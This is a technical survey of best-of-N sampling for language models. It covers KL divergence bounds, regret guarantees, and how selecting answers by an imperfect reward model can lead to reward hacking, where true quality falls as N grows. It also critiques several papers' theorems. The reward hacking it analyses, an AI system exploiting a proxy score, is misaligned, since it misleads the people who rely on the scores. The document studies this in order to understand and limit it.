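1. A single draw has token frequencies close to a given distribution ν with probability of about e^(−m·KL(ν ‖ p)).
2. Among e^(mδ) draws, these frequencies almost certainly occur if KL(ν ‖ p) is below δ, and almost certainly do not if it is above δ.
3. Best-of-N picks the highest reward among the frequencies that occur. It therefore maximises reward per token subject to a KL divergence of at most δ per token, which is the problem that the tilted policy solves.

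As m grows, the token frequencies and the reward per token of best-of-N converge to those of the tilted policy. The KL divergence between the two policies, divided by m, tends to zero.

Without the division by m, the divergence can still grow. The tilted policy's total reward varies between runs by an amount proportional to √m, while the highest reward among e^(mδ) draws varies by a roughly constant amount. This difference in spread adds about ½·log m nats to the divergence. So the conclusion in the paper's abstract that the two distributions must be close in KL divergence is too strong.

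The required N is also enormous unless δ is very small. For a 500-token answer, δ = 0.1 requires e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, draws, while best-of-64 corresponds to δ = 0.008. If N stays fixed as answers get longer, δ tends to zero and the gain per token shrinks roughly as 1/√m. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* makes the related point that, as answers get longer in this additive model, selecting among whole answers becomes inefficient compared with selecting each token separately.

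Mroueh gives a bound for finite N on the undivided KL divergence between best-of-N and the tilted policy whose own divergence from the reference model is log N. For rewards between −M and M, the bound is

√(2π)·(M/λ)·(e^(2M/λ) − 1)/√N.

This bound adds nothing for any N below about 10^14, despite its apparently fast convergence. The tilted policy can reach a divergence of log N only if λ is small enough that 2M/λ is at least √(8·log N). For these N, the exponential factor is then so large that the bound exceeds 2M/λ, a limit that already follows from the identity for the tilted policy.

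*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, October 2026) drops the assumption that tokens are independent. In its setting, each token may depend on a fixed number of preceding ones, and the reward is a sum over adjacent contexts. The divergence per token between best-of-N and the tilted policy still tends to zero when N = e^(mδ). This setting is closer to how language models generate text, but N must still grow exponentially, and the reward must still break up into local terms, which excludes rewards such as the correctness of a proof.

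Yang and colleagues conjecture that an unusually high or low reward is as improbable under best-of-N as under the tilted policy, to leading exponential order. A short calculation contradicts this. Let s be the reward per token to which both policies converge, and suppose that a single reference draw reaches a higher-than-average reward t with probability about e^(−m·I(t)). Then I(s) = δ.

- For t below s, best-of-N scores under t only if all e^(mδ) draws do. The probability is about exp(−e^(m(δ−I(t)))), which is doubly exponentially small, while the tilted policy's probability is only exponentially small.
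- For t above s, best-of-N reaches t with probability of about e^(−m(I(t)−δ)). For the tilted policy, with λ the temperature for the total reward, the probability is larger by a factor of about e^(m(t−s)/λ).

Best-of-N therefore has thinner tails on both sides. The conjecture is about large deviations, but the 2026 extension proves a large-deviation result only for the reference model.

### A ceiling on the gain

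The identity for the tilted policy also limits how much reward any policy can gain. Dropping its last term, which is never positive, leaves

J(π) ≤ λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ·log Z.

Mroueh assumes that rewards under the reference model are sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some standard deviation σ. Formally, λ·log Z is at most J(π_ref) + σ²/(2λ) for every λ. Substituting this and choosing the best value, λ = σ/√(2·KL), gives

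J(π) − J(π_ref) ≤ σ·√(2·KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

With the previous section's KL bound for best-of-N, this limit becomes σ·√(2(log N − (N−1)/N)), or 1.13σ at N = 4 and 2.52σ at N = 64. When rewards are normally distributed, the tilted policy reaches the limit exactly, while best-of-N gains 1.03σ at N = 4 and 2.34σ at N = 64. Experiments had already found that proxy reward rises roughly with the square root of KL divergence. Mroueh attributes this to a limit set by the reference model's rewards, which a better algorithm cannot exceed. The limit can be higher if the reference model's rewards have heavier tails. For sub-gamma distributions, one such class, it gains a term proportional to the KL divergence itself.

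An upper bound does not guarantee any gain. The same inequality also limits losses, so it holds even for a rule that returns the worst of 64 answers. The actual gain can also fall far below the bound. In the test-suite example, the pass rate can rise by at most 80 percentage points, while the bound grows without limit as N increases. To show that best-of-N gains at least a multiple of √(log N), Mroueh must also assume that the upper tail of the rewards is at least as heavy as a normal distribution's.

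Mroueh then transfers the ceiling from proxy reward to true reward, on the assumption that the two differ by at most ε on every answer. The true gain equals the proxy gain plus the change in the average of r* − r̂ between the reference model and best-of-N. That change is at most 2ε times the total variation distance between the two, so

true gain ≤ σ·√(2(log N − (N−1)/N)) + 2ε·TV,

where σ now describes the proxy and TV is the total variation bound from the previous section. The error term has a plus sign, so a less accurate proxy raises the ceiling, and the inequality cannot show that selection causes harm. The argument also works in the other direction, where it is more useful: the true gain is at least the proxy gain minus 2ε·TV, which is 1.84ε at N = 64. But a single answer that the proxy badly overrates makes ε large, however rare the answer is.

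For the policy tilted by the proxy, Mroueh shows that the gain in true reward is at most σ·√(2·KL) minus a penalty for overestimation. He offers this as an explanation of why true reward eventually falls. The penalty depends on an assumption that the proxy overrates the answers favoured by a policy tilted towards the true reward, and overrates them more as that policy moves away from the reference model. The result therefore describes the effect of overestimation without establishing when it occurs.

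Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a limit from the reward model's training data. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent normal variables, the data consist of M comparisons between answers, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. They prove that

true gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

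The KL term comes from the argument above. The data term arises because an answer absent from the comparisons has only average expected reward, so the gain can't exceed that of the best relevant answer in the data, which cover at most 2M answers. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the data term is 6.4 nats. Best-of-N reaches that value at about N = 1,600, and a larger N can't raise the ceiling on the gain.

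Their matching lower bound applies only to a dataset and proxy constructed for the purpose. In experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies, the predicted dependence on M explained 97% to 99% of the variation for both best-of-N and tilting. The independence assumption is still severe, because a reward model's usefulness depends largely on how well what it learns from some answers carries over to others.

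## What happens as N grows when the scores are wrong?

A larger N never lowers the true reward when the scores are correct, but when they are wrong, extra draws may keep raising it, stop raising it, or undo earlier gains. The outcome depends on the true reward of the answers at each proxy score and, for large N, almost entirely on the true reward of those with the highest proxy scores.

### True reward at each proxy quantile

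Let g(u) be the average true reward of reference answers at proxy quantile u. For example, g(0.9) is the average quality of answers that outscore exactly nine in ten others. Without ties, the quantile of the answer that best-of-N returns has density N·u^(N−1), so

J(π_N) = ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1)·g(u) du.

The proxy affects true reward only through g, which increases throughout if the proxy is perfect and is flat if the proxy is useless.

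As N grows, the integral depends mostly on a smaller and smaller range of g near 1. The winner comes from the top c/N of answers by proxy score with probability 1 − (1 − c/N)^N, or about 1 − e^(−c). About 95% of winners come from the top 3/N, which is the top 3% at N = 100 and the top 0.3% at N = 1,000. If g is bounded and continuous at 1, J(π_N) tends to g(1), regardless of how accurate the proxy is elsewhere.

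The effect of a single extra draw is also easy to calculate. Draw number N + 1 changes the result only if it outscores all the others, which has probability 1/(N+1), and it then displaces the answer that would otherwise have won. It follows that

J(π_{N+1}) − J(π_N) = (average true reward of the winner − that of the runner-up)/(N+1),

where the winner and runner-up are the two top scorers among N + 1 draws. True reward falls at exactly those N for which the runner-up is better on average than the winner.

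### Two faulty proxies

Suppose that true reward has a standard normal distribution, so the average answer is worth 0. The first proxy adds an independent normal error with the same variance as the true reward. Half the variance of the score then comes from true reward, and an answer with score s has an expected true reward of s/2. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of N averages √2·M_N, where M_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. Halving this gives

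J(π_N) = M_N/√2.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites the classical result that M_N is at most √(2·log N) and approaches this value as N grows. True reward therefore keeps rising, but slowly. This scorer needs about 3,000 draws to reach the true reward that a perfect scorer reaches with 100.

The second proxy scores 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly. The remaining one in 1,000 is worthless, with a true reward of 0, but outscores all the good ones. (The worthless answers are many different texts with different scores, so there are no ties.) Best-of-N avoids them only if none is among the N draws, which gives

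J(π_N) = 0.999^N · M_N.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | True reward, independent normal error | True reward, one answer in 1,000 overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With the second proxy, true reward peaks at about 2.28 near N = 130 and then falls to the level of an average answer. The KL divergence is the same for both proxies, so measuring it cannot reveal the drop.

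Accuracy on pairs of answers, a common test of reward models, would not reveal it either. The first proxy puts a random pair in the wrong order 25% of the time, and the second only 0.1%. The second proxy gives better results up to N = 346, but the first is better for larger N. A test set of 100 pairs would have only an 18% chance of containing a worthless answer.

### When accuracy levels off

A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives a third pattern. Best-of-N then returns an accepted answer if there is one, and otherwise a random rejected one. If the verifier accepts a share q of all answers, the accuracy is

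[1 − (1−q)^N] · (share correct among accepted) + (1−q)^N · (share correct among rejected).

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 22% of all answers, and 82% of those are correct. By the formula in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), accuracy rises from 20% at N = 1 to 52% at N = 4 and 80% at N = 16, and it never exceeds 82%.

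False acceptances affect this ceiling more than false rejections do. Halving the rate of false acceptances raises it to 90%, while eliminating false rejections raises it only to 83%. More draws can compensate for false rejections by producing other correct answers, but not for false acceptances.

Most reward models give graded scores, so either a correct or a wrong answer can score highest. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) bases its theory on this competition and finds four kinds of scaling, including steady improvement and reward hacking. It also finds that hacking can occur with normally distributed scores if the scores of wrong answers vary widely.

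Suppose, for example, that half of all answers are correct and that scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for wrong ones. The share of correct answers peaks at 69%, at a score of 1.8. It then declines because wrong answers' scores are more spread out and so include more extreme values, and it falls below 50% at scores above 3.5. Only 0.8% of answers score that high, and 39% of them are correct. As N grows, the accuracy of the selected answer tends to zero, even though correct answers score one point higher on average.

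The same paper reports that with an incomplete reward model, accuracy may converge only polynomially in N, whereas best-of-N with a perfect checker fails with probability (1−p)^N, where p is the share of correct answers. The quantile identity explains how convergence can be this slow. If the share of wrong answers at score quantile u shrinks in proportion to (1−u)^k as u approaches 1, the error rate of best-of-N shrinks roughly as 1/N^k. With k = 1, halving the error rate requires doubling N.

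The paper also derives a warning sign, based only on the reward scores, for excessive sampling. Scores alone cannot determine g, so any such test must assume something about how scores relate to correctness. The method is designed for rewards that separate correct from incorrect answers, and the paper leaves open the case where wrong answers score higher on average.

### Is a decline inevitable?

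Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call their main theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". It concerns selection rules with a single strength parameter, which for best-of-N is N, treated as a continuous quantity. The theorem has three conditions:

- For any two strengths, the ratio of the stronger rule's density to the weaker one's increases strictly with the proxy score.
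- The derivative of the log density with respect to the strength is continuous and strictly increasing in the proxy score.
- True reward, as a function of the proxy score, is bounded, non-negative and not zero everywhere.

Best-of-N meets the first two conditions. On the quantile scale, the density ratio is (N₂/N₁)·u^(N₂−N₁) and the derivative is 1/N + log u, and both increase with u. Adding a constant can make any bounded reward meet the third condition.

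The theorem's stated conclusion is that expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. Even if correct, this would not imply that reward eventually declines, because it also allows a steady rise or a fall followed by a rise (called "reward grokking" in the paper). The first worked proxy never produces a decline, although the theorem doesn't cover that example because its true reward is normally distributed and therefore unbounded. The theorem does cover a bounded reward with an accurate proxy, which never declines either.

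The single turning point doesn't follow from the conditions. In the proof, the derivative of true reward is the average of g(u)·(1/N + log u) over the answers that best-of-N returns. This product changes sign only once as u increases. The proof relies on a theorem by Karlin that such averages change sign no more often than the function being averaged. But the theorem requires the function to be the same for every N, and this one changes with N because of the 1/N term.

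A counterexample is g(u) = 13u − 23u² + 12u³, which is bounded, and positive for every u above 0. The identity gives

J(π_N) = N·[13/(N+1) − 23/(N+2) + 12/(N+3)].

True reward is 1.83 at N = 1, rises to 1.97 at N = 2, falls to 1.88 at N = 9, and then rises towards 2. The paper's classification still puts this g under "monotonic improvement" because it slopes upwards at both ends.

A weaker result can replace the theorem. Integrating the quantile identity by parts gives J(π_N) = g(1) − ∫₀¹ u^N·g′(u) du, and differentiating this with respect to N gives

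dJ/dN = ∫₀¹ u^N · (−log u)·g′(u) du.

Now the function (−log u)·g′(u) does not depend on N and has the same sign as g′(u), so Karlin's theorem implies that true reward under best-of-N, as a function of N, has no more turning points than g. If g has a single peak below the top of the score range, true reward eventually falls as N grows and never recovers. Whether real reward models have such a g is an empirical question. Even if the curve for each prompt has a single peak, the average over prompts can have several.

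Where there is a single peak, Khalaf and colleagues call its position the hacking threshold. Setting the derivative of the original identity to zero gives their equation for it:

∫₀¹ g(u)·(1 + N·log u)·u^(N−1) du = 0.

For the second worked proxy, the solution is about 130. Solving the equation requires g, and estimating g requires true rewards for a sample of answers. The paper suggests obtaining these once, from a stronger judge or a reward model too expensive for regular use. It then uses the threshold to tune several selection rules, including soft best-of-N.

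Khalaf and colleagues built the decline into their first experiment by setting the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where true reward falls as the score rises. The result therefore illustrates the theory without testing its premise. In the more informative second experiment, they trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, then applied them to 12,600 answers for each of 800 prompts. They report hacking thresholds for the runs where hacking appeared, and also discuss proxies that conflict with the true reward from the start, for which it is best not to select at all.

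### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how the outcome depends on the distribution of the proxy's error, defined as the proxy score minus the true reward. The error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0, so enormous errors are not very rare. Most of the paper is about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but two of its theorems concern the average true reward of answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold.

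These two theorems carry over to best-of-N. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random reference answer among those that score higher. Best-of-N therefore acts like a threshold at the runner-up's score, which rises with N.

Both theorems assume that the error is independent of the true reward:

- If the error has a heavy tail of a slightly stricter kind ("subexponential"), and the tail of true reward is sufficiently lighter, the average true reward above the threshold tends to the average over all reference answers.
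- If the tail of the error falls faster than every exponential, and true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward above the threshold grows without limit.

When the errors are heavy-tailed, an enormous score most likely comes from an enormous error rather than an excellent answer. Since the error is independent of quality, the selected answer is then no better on average than one drawn at random.

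Exponential errors lie between the two cases. If true reward is standard normal and the error is exponential with variance 1, the winner's mean true reward tends to 1 as N grows. This happens because the error is e times as likely to exceed any high level x − 1 as it is to exceed x, so conditioning on a very high score reweights the density of true reward v in proportion to e^v, which shifts its mean from 0 to 1. The mean squared reward error therefore does not determine what happens as N grows. For errors of the same variance, true reward rises without limit if they are normal, levels off at 1 if they are exponential, and eventually returns to 0 if they are heavy-tailed.

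If the reward model's errors are independent of true quality, heavy-tailed errors can undo the whole gain from selection, but they cannot push true reward below the reference average in the limit. It can end up below that average only if the errors are related to quality, as when a reward model overrates long answers that are worse. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice.

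They also point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward function prevents the catastrophic outcome in reinforcement learning. Squashing the scores into a bounded range doesn't help best-of-N, which uses only their order. The tail of the proxy score is therefore informative about best-of-N only on a scale where the score really is true reward plus an independent error. (Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use the tail of the scores to decide how cautiously to select.)

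Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case is realistic. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The evidence for Starling on sequences of random tokens was ambiguous. A search for extreme scores found only modest ones, on inputs that Llama would almost never generate.

This is reassuring about common errors but less so about rare ones. A fault that affects one answer in 100,000 would be absent from 16,000 samples 85% of the time, but could still dominate the results at N = 100,000. The tests also measured scores, not errors. The paper argues that light-tailed scores are a strong indication of light-tailed errors, but an error can do damage by placing a bad answer above the good ones, even if it doesn't produce a record score.

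### The best-of-N law of Gao and colleagues

The standard measurements of overoptimisation come from the 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues. Measuring true reward at large N with human judges would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored the winners with the gold model.

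The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the best-of-N curves with

true reward gain = d·(α − β·d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The researchers chose this formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They call this "a true advance prediction". For reinforcement learning, a different formula, d·(α − β·log d), fitted better.

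As the proxy grew, both constants changed smoothly and β decreased, so larger proxies could withstand more selection. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the model that generated the answers mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

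Under this law, the gain declines very gradually after its peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, it peaks at 6.25 nats, or N ≈ 1,400. At N = 60,000 it is still 93% of its highest value, and it would not return to zero until 25 nats, or about 2 × 10^11 draws.

The law fits the first worked proxy well with β close to zero, since true reward divided by d stays between 0.92 and 0.95 in all four rows of the table. For the second proxy, this ratio should fall linearly as d increases, but it goes from 1.29 to 1.19, 0.49 and 0.00 as d goes from 1.18 to 1.90, 2.43 and 2.87. The law therefore does not describe a proxy with one rare, severe fault. It also cannot hold for arbitrarily large N if true reward is bounded, because it predicts unlimited losses, while the quantile identity keeps J(π_N) within the range of g.

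Gao and colleagues analyze a general form of the first worked proxy and prove that, with independent normal errors, true reward must keep rising with the proxy score. True reward fell in their experiments, so they infer that such errors can't explain the result. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, where a feature such as length no longer indicates quality. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

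The gold model is also the study's main weakness, as the paper acknowledges. Comparing against it shows how far a small reward model departs from a larger one, but not how far either departs from what people want. If both models share an error, such as overrating confident wrong answers, the gold score keeps rising while real quality falls.

### What later work adds

Aouad and colleagues used the same experimental design, with 8,192 answers for each of 128 test prompts. They also found a law relating the gain to the amount of training data, whereas Gao and colleagues had found no clean one. As the number of training comparisons M grew from 600 to 300,000, the highest gain over all tested N rose roughly as the square root of log M, in line with their theory.

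However, this formula is not the only one that fits the data. For the smallest proxy, it explains 99.2% of the variation and plain log M explains 99.0%, a difference that is not statistically significant. For the two larger proxies, the square root fits better when the labels are free of noise. With noise that changed a third of the labels, the formula still explained about 95% to 96%. The theory assumes normally distributed rewards, but the gold scores for four example prompts were all skewed towards low values, so the pattern seems not to depend on exact normality. The experiments also stopped at N = 8,192, so if a curve was still rising there, its recorded maximum is not a true peak.

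Later work also makes the exact shape of the curves less certain, although the rise and fall itself has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-N, fitted about equally well.

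### A test in robot control

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-N sampling on a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The 60 simulated tasks had safety rules, such as not touching a human hand. At each decision, the model proposed N short movements. A verifier predicted the outcome of each in a physics simulator and picked the movement that scored best for safety and progress.

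The true outcome was also simulated, so the researchers could give the verifier errors of known size. They added random noise of 10 cm to the predicted object positions, or made the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly. The table shows results over all tasks, with the three faulty verifiers combined.

| | N = 1 | N = 75, perfect verifier | N = 75, faulty verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
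| Safety rule violated | 10.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

On average, selection with a faulty verifier still achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion, but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

Safe completion fell in some groups of tasks as N grew. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion in the hardest tasks near people fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. With noisy positions, safe completion in a task of handing over a can of soda fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75.

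These examples are weak evidence of a general decline. Khattar and colleagues state that they chose the groups after seeing the results. The first comparison uses 50 episodes at each N, so its drop amounts to six episodes, and the soda result uses ten. When they increased the repetitions from 10 to 18, the first decline remained, from 77% to 64%, but a similar decline in another group weakened. In the first group, the verifier's average score also fell between N = 30 and N = 75. This can happen because the quantile identity applies only to a single decision. Each episode contains many decisions, and earlier choices change the situations in which later ones are made.

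A more direct test held the situations fixed. The researchers took saved decisions with 75 candidates each and had the verifier with noisy positions choose among only the first N, discarding any movement it predicted to be unsafe. The number of chosen movements that broke a rule rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. Part of this increase may come from the way they counted, because at N = 5 they left out 268 decisions in which the verifier predicted all five candidates to be unsafe, and at N = 75 they left out none. Those decisions are probably among the more dangerous ones and could alone account for the 66 additional violations.

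## How much true reward can best-of-N guarantee?

Predicting how true reward rises and falls with N requires knowing the true reward at every proxy quantile. Users rarely know this, so a guarantee has to rely on less information. Huang and colleagues derive one from two numbers: the proxy's mean squared reward error and the comparator's coverage. They also construct cases where best-of-N does nearly as badly as the guarantee allows, and prove a limit on how well any selection method can do.

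### The setting

The analysis considers one prompt at a time. True and proxy rewards both lie between 0 and R_max, and ε²_RM covers only the answers to that prompt. A method may draw any number of answers. For each one, it receives the proxy score and the answer's probability under the language model, but not the true reward. Huang and colleagues call this the "sample-and-evaluate framework" and measure a method's efficiency by the number of draws. Best-of-N is a method of this kind that uses only the proxy scores.

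If both rewards are pass-or-fail, with values 0 and 1, ε²_RM is the share of answers that the proxy grades wrongly. The worked example below uses ε_RM = 0.01, which for a pass-or-fail grader means one wrong grade in 10,000. The proxy has to be this accurate on the prompt in question, which a good average over a benchmark doesn't ensure.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, but the error measure also depends on their size. A proxy equal to half the true reward has a large mean squared error but ranks every answer correctly. The theorems can therefore be applied to any transformation of the scores that keeps their order and stays between 0 and R_max, and the guarantee holds with the smallest error that such a transformation can achieve.

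### A limit for every method

Suppose the language model has 16 possible answers, all equally likely, and the proxy gives them all the same score. Fifteen of the scores are correct, but the true reward of the remaining answer is 0.04 higher than its score. The mean squared error is 0.04²/16 = 0.0001, so ε_RM is 0.01.

Nobody can tell from the scores which answer is better. Any method must return at least one of the 16 answers no more than one time in 16. If that answer is the better one, a comparator that always returns it has a coverage of 16 and earns at least 0.04 × 15/16 = 0.0375 more than the method. With C answers instead of 16, the hidden difference could be as large as √(C·ε²_RM) without changing the mean squared error, because it affects only one answer in C.

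This is why coverage matters. The proxy's error is small on average over the language model's answers, but the comparator may concentrate on answers where it is large. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much worse this can get. For any policy π,

average of |r̂ − r*| under π ≤ √(average of (π/π_ref)² · ε²_RM),

where the average on the right is over reference answers. For the comparator, the average squared ratio is C, so the limit is √(C·ε²_RM), the same quantity as in the example.

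Huang and colleagues prove a general version. Take any method and any language model that gives some answer with probability at most 1/16. For any C between 16 and the inverse of the lowest answer probability, there are a true reward, a proxy with mean squared error of at most ε²_RM, and a comparator with coverage of at most C, for which

regret ≥ ¼·√(C·ε²_RM).

The proof uses a proxy that is zero everywhere, so the method's output cannot depend on the true reward. The true reward is then positive for answers that the comparator is more likely than the method to return, and negative for answers that the comparator is less likely to return. If the method's output distribution is close to the language model's, the comparator is a mixture of the language model and its rarest answer. If the two distributions are far apart, the comparator is the language model, and the method does worse than a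 single sample from it.

The proof has a gap because it allows true rewards that are negative or exceed R_max, which the framework excludes. The inequality also cannot hold for arbitrarily large C, since regret never exceeds R_max. The example with equally likely answers stays within the permitted range as long as √(C·ε²_RM) is at most R_max, so it supports the same conclusion under that condition.

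### Imitating the comparator

The proof of the upper bound for best-of-N starts from the fact that best-of-N gets the highest proxy reward of any rule that picks one of the same N draws. The comparator is usually not such a rule, since it may return answers that aren't among the draws. The proof therefore needs a rule that picks one of the N draws and behaves almost like the comparator.

Rejection sampling in the statistical sense, which John von Neumann published in 1951, is such a rule. It has one parameter, M:

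1. Go through the N draws in order.
2. Accept each answer y with probability π*(y)/(M·π_ref(y)), or with certainty if this exceeds 1.
3. Return the first accepted answer, or a random one of the N draws if none is accepted.

Nobody has to run this procedure, which would require knowing the comparator's probabilities. It serves only as a stepping stone in the proof.

If M is at least the uniform coverage C∞, the fraction in step 2 never exceeds 1. The probability that a draw produces y and is accepted is then π*(y)/M, so accepted answers follow the comparator's distribution exactly. Each draw is accepted with probability 1/M, so all N fail with probability (1 − 1/M)^N, which is at most e^(−N/M).

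With a huge C∞, this would take a huge number of draws. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, analyse what happens with a smaller M. The sampler then returns some answers too rarely, namely those that the comparator makes more than M times as likely as the language model does. Their total probability under the comparator is at most C/M. This is Markov's inequality, since C is the average of π*/π_ref over the comparator's answers. If C/M is at most one half, each draw still has at least a 1/(2M) chance of acceptance, and the total variation distance between the sampler and the comparator is at most

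C/M + e^(−N/(2M)).

To come within δ of the comparator, the sampler therefore needs about C/δ draws, up to a logarithmic factor. Block and Polyanskiy show that in the worst case no other way of choosing among the draws needs far fewer. They also show that a bound on KL divergence would be a poor substitute for coverage, because the number of draws that suffices is then about e^(KL/δ), or 22,000 for a KL divergence of 1 nat and δ = 0.1.

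### The upper bound

Write π_R for the rejection sampler's policy and Ĵ for expected proxy reward. The regret of best-of-N is the sum of four differences:

J(π*) − J(π_N) = [J(π*) − J(π_R)] + [J(π_R) − Ĵ(π_R)] + [Ĵ(π_R) − Ĵ(π_N)] + [Ĵ(π_N) − J(π_N)].

Huang and colleagues bound them one at a time.

1. The sampler imitates the comparator imperfectly. This costs at most R_max times the total variation distance, or R_max·(C/M + e^(−N/(2M))).
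2. The proxy may underrate the sampler's answers. Accepted answers are at most twice as likely as under the comparator, so by Cauchy–Schwarz they contribute at most 2√(C·ε²_RM). Runs without an accepted answer add at most ε_RM.
3. The third difference is never positive. Both rules choose from the same N draws, and best-of-N takes the one with the highest proxy score.
4. The proxy may overrate the answers that best-of-N returns. Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely, so the average squared ratio is at most N, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives √(N·ε²_RM). (The exact average squared ratio without ties, N²/(2N−1), would improve this by a factor of about √2.)

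M appears only in the proof, so the analyst can choose it freely. With M = N/log(4R²_max/ε²_RM), the exponential term in step 1 contributes only ε_RM/2. For N of at least 2C·log(4R²_max/ε²_RM), the regret is then at most

R_max·C·log(4R²_max/ε²_RM)/N + √(N·ε²_RM) + 2√(C·ε²_RM),

plus a small multiple of ε_RM. Since N is larger than C, the last two terms are at most a constant times the second. Without constants, the bound is

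R_max·C·log(R_max/ε_RM)/N + √(N·ε²_RM).

The first term is the cost of drawing too few answers to compete with the comparator, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the cost of trusting the proxy, and it grows with N. The terms are equal when N is (R_max·C·log(R_max/ε_RM)/ε_RM)^(2/3), and the bound is then of order

(R_max·C·ε²_RM·log(R_max/ε_RM))^(1/3).

Apart from the logarithm, the best N scales as ε_RM^(−2/3) and the guaranteed regret as ε_RM^(2/3), while the limit for every method is proportional to ε_RM. If ε_RM falls by a factor of 1,000, the guaranteed regret for best-of-N falls only by a factor of about 100.

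### The guarantee with uniform coverage

When the comparator's uniform coverage is small, the proof can set M = C∞. The sampler's accepted answers then follow the comparator exactly, and the term C/M disappears. Again without constants, for N of at least C∞, the regret is at most

R_max·e^(−N/C∞) + √(N·ε²_RM).

The first term now falls exponentially, so N only needs to be about C∞·log(R_max/ε_RM). The regret is then of order √(C∞·ε²_RM·log(R_max/ε_RM)). Apart from the logarithm, its dependence on ε_RM matches the lower bound for any method.

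The table compares the two guarantees for R_max = 1, ε_RM = 0.01 and a coverage of 16, with constants dropped.

| N | Bound from average coverage, C = 16 | Bound from uniform coverage, C∞ = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 1.08 | 0.10 |
| 379 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 1,024 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 8,192 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In the middle column, the two terms are equal at N = 379, where the bound is 0.39. The bound's minimum is slightly lower, 0.37 at N = 601. In the last column, N = 74 is almost exactly the best choice. The general limit of ¼·√(C·ε²_RM) is 0.01.

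With all constants included, the lowest regret bound from average coverage is 0.58, at N of about 1,050, and the bound from uniform coverage is 0.18 at N = 74. Regret can be at most 1, so a guarantee of 0.58 is weak, even though the proxy is very accurate. Even without constants, the average-coverage bound stays below 1 only if ε_RM is at most about 0.05.

The guarantee that applies depends on the comparator. In a pass-or-fail task, the natural comparator draws at random from the correct answers. This raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so C and C∞ both equal the inverse of the share of correct answers, and the better guarantee applies. Huang and colleagues note that for a policy tilted by a graded reward, C∞ can be exponentially large while C stays moderate.

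Both coverage numbers can also be large when the comparator is barely better than the language model. For the first section's comparator, which copies the language model except for returning a one-in-a-million answer 1% of the time, C is about 101 and C∞ about 10,000. With ε_RM = 0.01, the average-coverage bound is 0.72 at its balancing N, and the uniform bound is above 1 for every N it covers. But a single draw from the language model has a regret of at most 0.01, because the two policies differ only 1% of the time. An additional theorem in the paper's appendix partly fixes this by replacing C in the first term with the smallest M at which rejection sampling loses little of the comparator's probability. Its bound is about 0.25 at N = 10.

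### How pessimistic is the second term?

The verifier from the previous section accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. When 20% of answers are correct, it misgrades 6% of all answers, so ε²_RM is 0.06. A comparator that returns only correct answers has C = C∞ = 5.

At N = 7, which is about C∞·log(1/ε_RM), the uniform-coverage bound is 0.89, ignoring constants, while the actual regret is 0.32. At N = 64, the bound is 1.96, almost twice the largest possible regret. The actual regret has fallen to 0.18 by then and stays there for larger N.

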